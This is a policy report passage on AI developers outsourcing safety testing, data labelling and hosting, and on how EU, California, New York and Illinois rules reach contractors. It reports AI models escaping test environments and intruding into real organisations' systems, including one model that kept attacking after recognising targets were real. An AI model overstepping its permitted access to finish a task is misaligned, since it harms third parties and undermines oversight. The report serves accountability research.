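Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. It began assigning auditors centrally and fixing their fees in 2015, after the High Court approved the change. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a funder of the study, states that officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending independent experts to repeat measurements on site. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the system but did not adopt them. Whether auditors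 stay truthful without on-site back-checks is still unknown and can't be determined from the original experiment.

Gujarat's approach makes it easier than England's to find enough inspectors. Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the plants but left the audits to private firms, and more firms volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. England gave both the choice of inspector and the decisions to one public body, which then had to find enough specialists, and a queue formed. A state could avoid some of that queue by approving many inspectors and assigning them itself, if it also paid for independent checks on their work.

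### From pollution to rare accidents

Pollution is unusually easy to check. A second team can take another reading at the same chimney ten days later, and each plant produces many readings a year. Serious accidents are too rare to measure this way. Suppose each plant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, and better audits halved it. Over two years, the researchers would have expected about 0.5 accidents among the 240 plants in the old system and 0.2 among the 233 in the new one. The chance of no accident in either group would have been 49 percent, so the experiment could not have detected the improvement.

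Back-checks can still work for factors that contribute to accidents, if someone can measure them twice. A second laboratory could test steel from the same casting, and another engineer could repeat a stress calculation. Back-checks are harder to use when two competent inspectors might reasonably disagree, for example about whether a new building design is safe enough. Their findings could then differ because of honest judgement, and a bonus for matching the second inspector might encourage the first to guess what the second would write.

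## What safety-critical work do AI developers place with other firms, and what has gone wrong?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. All four hire other firms to do safety-critical work, and they often choose and pay their outside testers, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. In 2026 one testing firm left its machines connected to the internet by mistake, and models from all four developers entered real organisations' computer systems.

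### Dangerous-capability tests and red teaming

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to help choose safeguards, so a test that understates the danger could lead it to release the model with too little protection.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and give others to external evaluators, outside organisations that test models or safeguards. An evaluator often receives a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. The developer switches off the filters that normally block misuse, because it wants to know what the model can do without them.

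An evaluator's contract determines how much the evaluator can see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked with Anthropic on very different terms. In October 2026, three METR reviewers assessed Anthropic's judgement of the risks from its own models, using only Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

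METR had much wider access when it investigated Anthropic's part in the 2026 testing accidents. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR could read test records from outside the period in question, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) later reported that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. An outsider who knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's work couldn't tell whether METR had read one document or searched the company's systems.

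A developer that gives an evaluator an unreleased model also depends on the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key from it that gave access to publicly available AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

In red teaming, people try to defeat a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began red teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in GPT-5. They agreed to continue between product launches. AISI doesn't need OpenAI's fees, but it relies on OpenAI for access to the model. OpenAI also planned to hire private red-teaming organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. To judge their work, an outsider would need to know which firms they were, how long they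 had, and whether OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found before release.

### Labelled data and training environments

Developers buy much of their training data. Data labellers mark up images, write sample answers and score models' replies. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such data. Developers use some of the scores to train models to follow safety guidelines, so bad scores can make a model behave dangerously.

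Labelling firms often work closely with developers during training, and may learn which abilities a developer is trying to improve in an unannounced model. Many employ people in several countries. Large investments in these firms attract publicity, but it is much harder to find out who labelled the data for a particular model, where they worked and who checked them.

Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a labelling firm that had been a major partner of OpenAI, xAI and Google. Some of Scale's customers then questioned its neutrality. Scale would not count as Meta's affiliate under a definition that required majority ownership, but it might under one based on the power to control, like the one in the US debarment rules.

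A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and receives a score. The task might be to repair faulty software, with a point for each test the repaired software passes. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Hovde reports that data companies often supply the tools for these environments or develop them jointly with AI developers. Little is public about who builds what. Labelbox, a supplier, identifies its customer only as "a leading AI lab" in the title of a case study that Hovde cites.

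Contractors may also work with models that lack the usual protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case. A list of Anthropic's suppliers would identify the contractors but wouldn't show whether the models they used had those protections.

A security failure can start with a supplier several steps removed from the AI developer. Information from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to help train AI models, helped outsiders gain access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, a software supplier. It also repeats an allegation that LiteLLM had relied on fake security credentials from its own supplier, Delve. Even if that allegation is wrong, an auditor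 with the right to examine only Anthropic and Mercor could not have examined LiteLLM, where the breach seems to have begun.

### Cloud hosting

Developers rent many of the data centres where they train and store models. Amazon and Google supply computing to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI. Google also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Announcements of cloud deals usually include the price or the amount of computing, but seldom state which of the cloud company's staff could access a stored model or whether the developer may inspect the data centre.

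Cloud companies publish third-party certificates of their security, but these cover only the provider's own controls. A developer can still leave its part of the system open by mistake. The EU directly supervises large cloud companies under DORA to protect banks and insurers. Inspectors could find that a bank's payments were secure without examining how the cloud company protects an AI model.

### How models reached real systems in Irregular's tests

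Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). It builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can attack them. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine.

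In the tests that went wrong, the developers had told their models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines could reach the internet. Some models came across real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic discovered this because of an accident at another developer. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case did not involve Irregular. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests of its Claude models and stopped all cyber evaluations. It had identified three incidents by 24 July.

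Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs led to intrusions, four at one organisation and one at each of two others. In those four runs, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it put harmful software online that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

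Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of these runs at random, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking any of the six. It could have found the cause much more easily by checking before the tests whether the machines could reach an outside website. Anthropic listed a careful check of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

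Anthropic said in September that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems. METR's involvement had helped to uncover an intrusion before METR reported anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and that the same partner had built all four evaluations.

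### When each developer found out and went public

| Developer | Date of the intrusions | Private notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July; the January case on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Not in its statement | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
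| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

Irregular has said that it told all the relevant developers in late July. It did not mention that Anthropic had found its own incidents and told Irregular about them. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after that.

OpenAI (2026) attributes its incident to a misconfigured testing environment. A made-up target shared its name with a real web domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, though its audit was still going on.

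Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Meta said it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked not only about Irregular's error but also about how Meta contained its models, how it watched for unusual behaviour, and who could authorise a test with reduced safeguards, all of which were Meta's responsibility whoever ran the machines.

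Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity testing, and stopped each time once it identified them as real. The incidents became public only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. But if every developer had taken Google's view, the public and other developers using similar tests would have learned less.

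Irregular's silence about its customers also delayed public knowledge. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not say whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said it had notified Google roughly a week before that report. It may have owed its customers confidentiality, but the public didn't hear about Google for another six weeks.

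### Irregular's explanations

Irregular published its first detailed account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August, apparently on the 14th. It concentrates on one test, in which a model played the accomplice of a dishonest employee at an invented company. Irregular normally checks that the names of invented companies don't belong to real firms, but this time it missed a little-known web domain. In a few runs, models targeted the real domain even though their instructions gave addresses inside the simulation.

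Irregular said that testing a model typically takes thousands of simulations, which it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete. It said the intrusions happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, generally after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot because a model in a hacking test is supposed to do things that would look suspicious anywhere else.

Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, changing one company name would not have solved the problem, because the open internet connection affected several tests. Irregular also said that it had waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented publicly, though Google had not yet done so.

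At a conference in London on 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg, he said that a misunderstanding had left the tests without the isolation that Irregular intended. He called the fix "very straightforward" and said Irregular had solved the problem the same day. The repair may have been that quick and simple once the company knew what was wrong, but the first known intrusion took place in January and nobody identified any of the intrusions until July.

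According to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled connection because real attackers use the internet. An Irregular engineer could therefore have seen a live connection and thought it was normal, while a developer assumed there was none.

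### Poor supplier oversight or deliberate evasion

The public evidence points to poor oversight of a supplier. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the case is mainly about managing suppliers because all four developers used the same faulty test environment, whereas it would mainly have been about what AI can do if they had separately lost control of four models.

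The developers had hired Irregular to look for dangers in their models, so the contract added a check. They had nothing obvious to gain from the open connection. It made the test results less reliable, because a model that went to a real website was no longer attempting the exercise. It also exposed the developers to public criticism and possible legal claims. Anthropic searched for the incidents on its own initiative and published them within a week of finding the first three.

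Anthropic relied on Irregular's environment to contain its models. It acknowledges that neither company knew about the open connection and that either could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly. Nobody was watching the runs closely enough to stop one in progress. Similarly, ValuJet and SabreTech could each have stopped the shipment of oxygen generators, but neither did.

A separate accident at AISI in July shows that better monitoring was possible. In tests where AISI had deliberately given models internet access, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's January incident, by comparison, went unnoticed for about seven months.

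Supplier error let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real, while Gemini and an experimental Anthropic model stopped. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

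Most of this evidence comes from companies with reputations to protect. "Misconfiguration by Irregular" is a convenient explanation for a developer because it puts the blame on another firm, while "misunderstanding" spreads the blame more evenly. An investigator would need the contracts, the instructions for each test and the messages between the companies to settle who was responsible for sealing off the machines. Responsibility would look very different if those records showed that a developer had asked Irregular to leave the connection open while telling others it was closed, but no public account suggests this.

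Anthropic lifted its pause on outside cyber tests of unreleased models at the end of August, with new conditions. Evaluators must now run the tests in hardened environments without internet access and monitor them continuously. Before a test, the model must look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and decides when a test must stop. These measures address the causes fairly directly, but each developer will decide how strictly to apply its own rules.

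### Dependence on a few evaluators

Irregular had only 50 employees in September 2026, co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026). Yet it tested models for four of the world's leading AI developers. Nevo said that no customers had left over the incidents and that the company was discussing closer partnerships with them.

When AI developers share an evaluator, one error can affect all of them at once. Suppose each evaluator has a 5 percent chance of making a serious configuration error in a year, and the error affects all of its customers. If four developers each use a different evaluator, and the errors are independent, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one developer is affected, but only a 1 in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5 percent, because any error affects all four.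 The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 a year under either arrangement.

One advantage of a shared evaluator is that it can check all its customers' tests for a fault that one of them reports. Irregular could do this once Anthropic had reported its findings. Four separate evaluators might have taken much longer to share what they found, or might never have done so.

A developer that depends on an evaluator is also less able to threaten to leave, like a navy with only one or two foundries to buy from. A developer with a launch date to meet may hesitate to drop an evaluator that already has the necessary test environments. Irregular's customers may have stayed because they were satisfied with its response or because they had few alternatives.

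Irregular's work is not always independent of the models it tests. Nevo said the company was also strengthening models' defensive capabilities and helping to train them. It could not independently audit a model it had helped to train, even if its tests were excellent. Such conflicts are harder to avoid because there are few evaluators. METR, the obvious alternative for an outside review, has examined incidents for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

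### Microsoft's tests of GPT-4 in India

A commercial partner can also test or release a developer's model. In 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for these tests. He had heard this from others. He also said that after the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

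A Microsoft spokesman at first denied the claim and said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that Bing had shown some users results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Microsoft's correction therefore supports the central claim that it tested an early GPT-4 on the public without prior review. Its reasons are not established. Microsoft may have thought a small trial didn't count as a release, been in a hurry, or wanted to avoid the board. Releases were supposed to go through the board, but Microsoft evidently could put the model into Bing before the board had approved it. The review would have been harder to skip if the model could not technically run in a public product until the board unlocked it.

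This case comes closest to a firm bypassing a check, but it doesn't show OpenAI using Microsoft to escape one. No public account of these cases documents an AI developer placing work with a contractor or affiliate to avoid a check. That is limited reassurance, because developers publish few of their contracts, and the intrusions in Irregular's tests went undiscovered for months even though there is no sign that anyone was trying to hide them.

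## Do AI laws and codes reach contractors and affiliates?

AI safety laws place most of their duties on the company that develops a model and reach other firms mainly through that company. How each law defines a developer and what it requires developers to disclose determine what a regulator or auditor can learn about contracted work.

Four test cases bring out the differences. In each, an invented AI company is preparing to launch a model:

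1. An outside firm runs the safety tests.
2. A sister company trains the model.
3. A partner tests the model, or offers it to users, before the launch.
4. Another firm modifies the model.

### The instruments and their status

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
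| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with a link to New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the auditors it designates | Signed September 2026, criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
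| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Signed September 2026, registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |

The three state laws on frontier AI developers, in California, New York and Illinois, use similar definitions. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the starting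 date of the Illinois law.

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It regulates general-purpose models broadly and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

### Results for the four cases

| Instrument | Outside firm tests | Sister company trains | Partner tests or deploys early | Another firm modifies |
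|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider answers for the tests | The company that has the model developed and launches it is the provider | Exempt before launch, except real-world testing | The modifier becomes a provider above a compute threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Follows the AI Act | The signatory must assess risks before launch | Follows the AI Act |
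| California SB 53 | The developer discloses how far outsiders took part | The sister is a developer, and group revenue counts | Deployment, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Unclear if the modifier uses little computing |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | The sister is a developer, and group revenue counts | A firm that only deploys is not covered | Later computing counts, but small modifiers are unclear |
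| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, and a yearly audit of the developer | As in California, but firms acting together can count as one | As in California, with research also exempt | As in California |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one | SB 813 requires independence from affiliates too | No rule | No rule |
| White House accord | Signatories promise an outside auditor or evaluator | No mention of affiliates | Signatories' own controls only | No rule |

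### An outside firm runs the safety tests

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it and test it against deliberate attacks. The provider can hire another firm to do this but remains responsible for the result. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

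These powers are directed at the provider. If the testing firm holds the only record of a failed test, the Commission has to get it through the provider, which may not know the record exists. The Commission can partly make up for this by repeating the test, since it has the power to run its own evaluation.

The Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further on outside testing. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The second exception could matter because there are few evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it had to show compliance with the Act in other ways.

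California requires disclosure instead. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act went further by including a third-party audit, but the final law omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

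None of the three state laws requires the testing firm to report what it finds. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the testing firm notices an incident first, the developer's deadline doesn't start until the developer finds out. Under American nuclear rules, by contrast, a supplier of basic components must report a defect itself.

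The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or very large losses, though it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The intrusions in Irregular's tests, which caused no reported deaths or injuries, would probably not qualify.

California and Illinois both let members of the public report incidents, so an engineer at the testing firm could report one. But the whistleblower protections in both laws are for a developer's "covered employees", whose work includes handling the risk of such incidents. The engineer doesn't work for the developer, so she would probably have to rely on other employment law if her firm punished her for reporting.

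### A sister company trains the model

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. An AI company that has its sister company train a model and then launches it under its own brand is therefore the provider, as it would be if it had hired an unrelated contractor. The definition depends on who commissions and sells the model, so nobody has to decide whether the two companies are affiliates.

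American definitions of a frontier developer depend on who trained the model. California's covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The sister company trained the model, so it is a developer, and the AI company could be one too if it ordered the training. Illinois uses nearly the same words. Wiley's summary of New York's definition mentions only a person who has trained a frontier model. If the sister company trained the model on its own initiative and licensed it to the AI company, the AI company might not count as a developer in any of the three states.

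California and Illinois require a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. If a sister company develops the model and hands it only to the AI company, the sister could argue that it hasn't deployed the model because a company in the same group isn't a third party. Neither statute defines "third party", though a court could find that the sister deployed the model through the AI company. The states could avoid this argument by naming the company that sells the model as a responsible party, as the EU does.

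The case is harder if the companies split the training. Suppose the sister company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the AI company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications together, so the training total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the finished model is a frontier model.

It is less clear whether California would have a frontier developer to hold responsible. SB 53 also requires that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company used 10^26 operations itself. A court might attribute all the computing to the company that finished the model, but if it counted only each company's own share, neither would qualify. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no similar rule for their computing.

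Illinois handles this better, because its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore treat the two companies as one developer. California could adopt the same wording through its existing review process, in which its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

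### A revenue threshold with and without affiliates

Suppose the sister company that trains the model had $80 million in revenue last year, all of it licence fees from the AI company. The AI company had $300 million in revenue from customers, and their parent company had $170 million from other businesses.

The sister company's own revenue is far below $500 million. Adding its affiliates' revenue brings the total to $550 million (80 + 300 + 170), so it is a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's analysis, confirms that New York also counts affiliates' revenue.

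That total counts the $80 million twice, first as money customers paid the AI company and then as a fee the AI company paid its sister. Without the internal payment, the group had revenues of $470 million and would fall below the threshold. The California and Illinois statutes refer to the "annual gross revenues" that the companies had "collectively", and have no rule on payments within a group. Accountants normally remove such payments from a group's accounts, so the sister would have a reasonable argument that it isn't large.

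The result also depends on ownership. If the AI company were an independent distributor, its revenue wouldn't count, and the sister and parent would have combined revenue of only $250 million. The $100 billion in revenue of a cloud company with a minority stake in the sister would count only if the cloud company controlled the sister. Both statutes define an affiliate by direct or indirect control, but unlike the US debarment rules, neither explains what counts as control.

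All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only those above the threshold for a large developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The main civil penalties in both states also apply only to large developers.

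Counting affiliates' revenue doesn't change whether the best-known developers are covered, because their own revenue runs to billions of dollars. It matters more for a new laboratory that a rich company sets up as a separate subsidiary. The revenue test still doesn't cover an independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, even if its model is the most capable in the world. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test, so they would apply to that start-up if it launched its model in Europe.

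### Counting an affiliate is different from auditing it

A sister company's revenue can make a developer subject to audit without giving the auditor any right to enter the sister company's offices. California's SB 53 uses "affiliate" only in the term's definition and in the revenue test, and California requires no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires one. The Illinois statute also uses "affiliate" only for the revenue test.

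A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks and disclosure. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls.

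The audit can cover contracted work through the framework. If a developer promises in its framework that outside firms will test its models only on machines without internet access, the auditor can ask for proof. Without such a promise, the auditor has much less to check, because the developer writes the framework itself.

The rules on the audit mention contractors once. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for ensuring that the developer, "its employees, and its contractors" implement them. This lets the auditor ask who at the AI company supervises its testing firm, but doesn't give the auditor a right to inspect that firm.

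The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The statute doesn't limit these materials to those the developer holds, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the sister company's training records. But the penalties for a missing or inadequate audit fall on the developer. If the sister company or the testing firm refused to cooperate, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's contract with it or on pressure from their common owner.

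A developer therefore has a reason to put audit rights into its contracts, but a weaker one than an American aircraft repair station has, because the Illinois audit rules don't take a model off the market if a contractor refuses access. The civil penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue.

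The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking. It publishes the report with redactions, which can protect trade secrets, and sends the state the redacted copy. If the developer treated the identity of its testing firm as a trade secret, the public might not learn that the firm had caused a problem. The developer has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

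From 2027, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to file a yearly disclosure statement, and a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. This would help officials trace the parent company, but it wouldn't necessarily identify the sister company, because the statement doesn't list the owners' other companies. It doesn't list contractors either, and Illinois has no equivalent of the list of maintenance providers that airlines give the FAA.

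### A partner tests or deploys the model before launch

Microsoft's tests of an early GPT-4 in India show why the meaning of "deploy" matters. Suppose an AI company gives a partner a new frontier model, and the partner tests it on some users of its search engine a month before the official launch.

In California, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and it must publish its transparency report by then, regardless of the official launch date. But the definition excludes giving a third party the model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Illinois also excludes research. The exception makes sense for a firm that runs safety tests, because the developer can't publish test results before the tests are done.

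The partner might claim the exception too, since a small trial evaluates the model. But people who type a question into a search engine are arguably using a product, even if the partner hopes to learn from them. A court would have to decide whether the trial's primary purpose was to evaluate the model or to provide a product. A rule that counted any release to members of the public as deployment would settle the question in advance.

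In either case, the developer has the duty to report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law does not cover companies that only use, deploy, license or host other companies' models. If the partner made the model available to users without the developer's knowledge, the partner would not have to report to New York, and the developer could argue that it had not deployed the model.

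The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a public trial in Europe would not be exempt. A trial in India probably wouldn't come under the Act at all, because the model would not yet be on the EU market. New York's law is also limited by territory. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a New York developer could be covered wherever its partner ran the trial.

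The Commission may still learn of such a model early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, and it can know this before training is complete. This duty doesn't depend on who tests the model or where.

If the partner is a sister company, its early use might count as internal use by the group instead of deployment. California and Illinois both require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use, by default every three months. A large developer would therefore have some duty whether the early use counted as internal use or deployment, but officials could learn of it up to three months late.

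### Another firm modifies the model

A customer may train a model further to make it better at law or chemistry. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the customer as a new provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the customer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

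Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the customer uses 2 × 10^25, about 7 percent of that, to modify it. This is below the limit of 10^26, so the customer is not a provider. If the customer could not estimate the original figure, its limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification would make it a provider with systemic-risk duties. A developer that keeps secret how much computing it used could impose heavier duties on its customers.

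The guidelines treat later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. So an AI company that hires a contractor to retrain its model stays responsible for the result, however little computing the contractor uses. The computing threshold matters only for firms that modify the model for their own purposes.

California counts the original training and later modifications together, so the customer's version, at 3.2 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. The customer used only a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, so whether it is a frontier developer depends on the same uncertain wording as in split training. If it isn't one, possibly no one has to publish a report on the modified version, because the original developer's duty covers only versions that it deploys. New York also counts later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster, and its law doesn't cover firms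 that merely build applications on someone else's model. A firm that retrains the model does more than that, so it is less clear whether the law covers it.

Computing is easy to write into a rule, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. The customer could use a thousandth of the EU limit and still turn a model that refuses to help with biological weapons into one that doesn't. A rule could instead cover any modification that weakens safeguards. Regulators would find that rule harder to apply, because the modifier would have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

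### Who may act as the auditor

The Illinois Act bars an auditor if it or the developer has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the findings. The developer still chooses the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and Illinois has no programme of repeat checks. The ban also doesn't mention affiliates. If the developer's parent company owned an auditing firm, that firm and the developer might hold no stake in each other. The word "independent" should rule the firm out, but an express ban would be safer.

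California's SB 813 has wording that Illinois lacks on an auditor's ties to a company's affiliates. The text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are expert auditors of AI. The agency must consider whether an auditor depends, in its operations or management, on the company it assesses "or its affiliates". It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

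*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as the first American framework for independent assessment of AI risks. The law expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor under this framework. The main incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

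The companion law, AB 1405, sets licensing rules for auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed both bills on the same day. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to the digest, the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. This limit is weak because an auditor who hopes to be hired next year has a reason to be lenient now.

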